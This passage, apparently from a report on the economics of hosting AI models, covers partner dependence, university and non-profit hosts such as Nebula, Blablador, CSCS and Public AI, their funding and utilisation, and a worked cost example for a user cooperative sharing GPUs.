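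A host can depend on a partner in the same way. Activant Capital points out that when Fireworks sells through Azure, Microsoft keeps the customer's account and billing. If Microsoft later ran the models itself, Fireworks would have few direct ways to keep those customers.

### Hosts that need not make a profit

A university can host models without competing on price, because it sets its own budget and already has users. Ahmed and colleagues describe several examples from a workshop of more than 80 people in Delft in March 2026. Nebula, at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, has two GPUs and has served up to about 35 people at once. It forwards requests to commercial models when users need them. TULIP, at Delft University of Technology, runs several models on three GPUs.

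University-run services have benefits that don't appear in a price per token. Researchers can keep confidential interviews on the university's own machines. They can also use the same model for years, whereas a commercial developer may withdraw its model mid-project and force them to repeat experiments. A university doesn't always have to promise service around the clock, so it can do without some of the spare hardware a commercial host needs.

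One institution at the workshop counted about 3.5 million requests a month from its network to commercial AI providers. Two or three GPUs could not serve all of those requests, particularly if many came from agents. Blablador, a service for German research centres, had to limit each user's request rate once agents became common.

To keep running, such a host needs money for staff and new hardware every year. Ahmed and colleagues found that funding often comes from individual research projects, although the whole university uses the service. When a project ends, the GPUs still work, but there may be nobody whose job is to maintain them. Blablador began largely as one person's work, grew to four people and was hiring more.

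Limiting the service helps control costs. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) offers only a few models, to keep its chips busy, and doesn't host private ones, according to its *LLM Inference API Service*. This avoids having ten models that each use a small part of a chip.

A non-profit host can depend heavily on gifts, as Public AI did. For the launch of Apertus in September 2025, it planned three servers with eight A100 chips each, at a cost of about $124,000 in Amazon credits over three months, according to its post *Behind the scenes* (2026). That is about $2.36 per chip-hour, or about $17 a month for each of the 2,500 simultaneous users it planned for. Public AI kept the chips 70 to 80 per cent busy, and the credits lasted longer than expected.

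After the launch period, Public AI moved the smaller version of Apertus, with 8 billion weights, to ordinary Intel processors, which are cheaper to rent. Its *About the Inference Utility* (2025) describes funding from donated GPU time and advertising, with state funding and paid subscriptions planned for later. Public AI says it also has grants from Mozilla and other foundations. High utilisation lowers the cost of free service but brings in no money to replace the donations when they run out.

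A cooperative could be more secure, because its users would pay for it. Suppose ten small organisations each average eight simultaneous requests at their busiest. If each rented a private chip at $5,000 a month, most of each chip's capacity would go unused. If all ten were willing to share, they would need only two chips, at $2,380 a month each, and the half-time engineer, for a total of $15,160 a month. Each member would pay about $1,500, less than a third of the private fee. If one left, the other nine would each pay about $170 a month more, so members would have to commit for at least as long as the cooperative's own rental contract.
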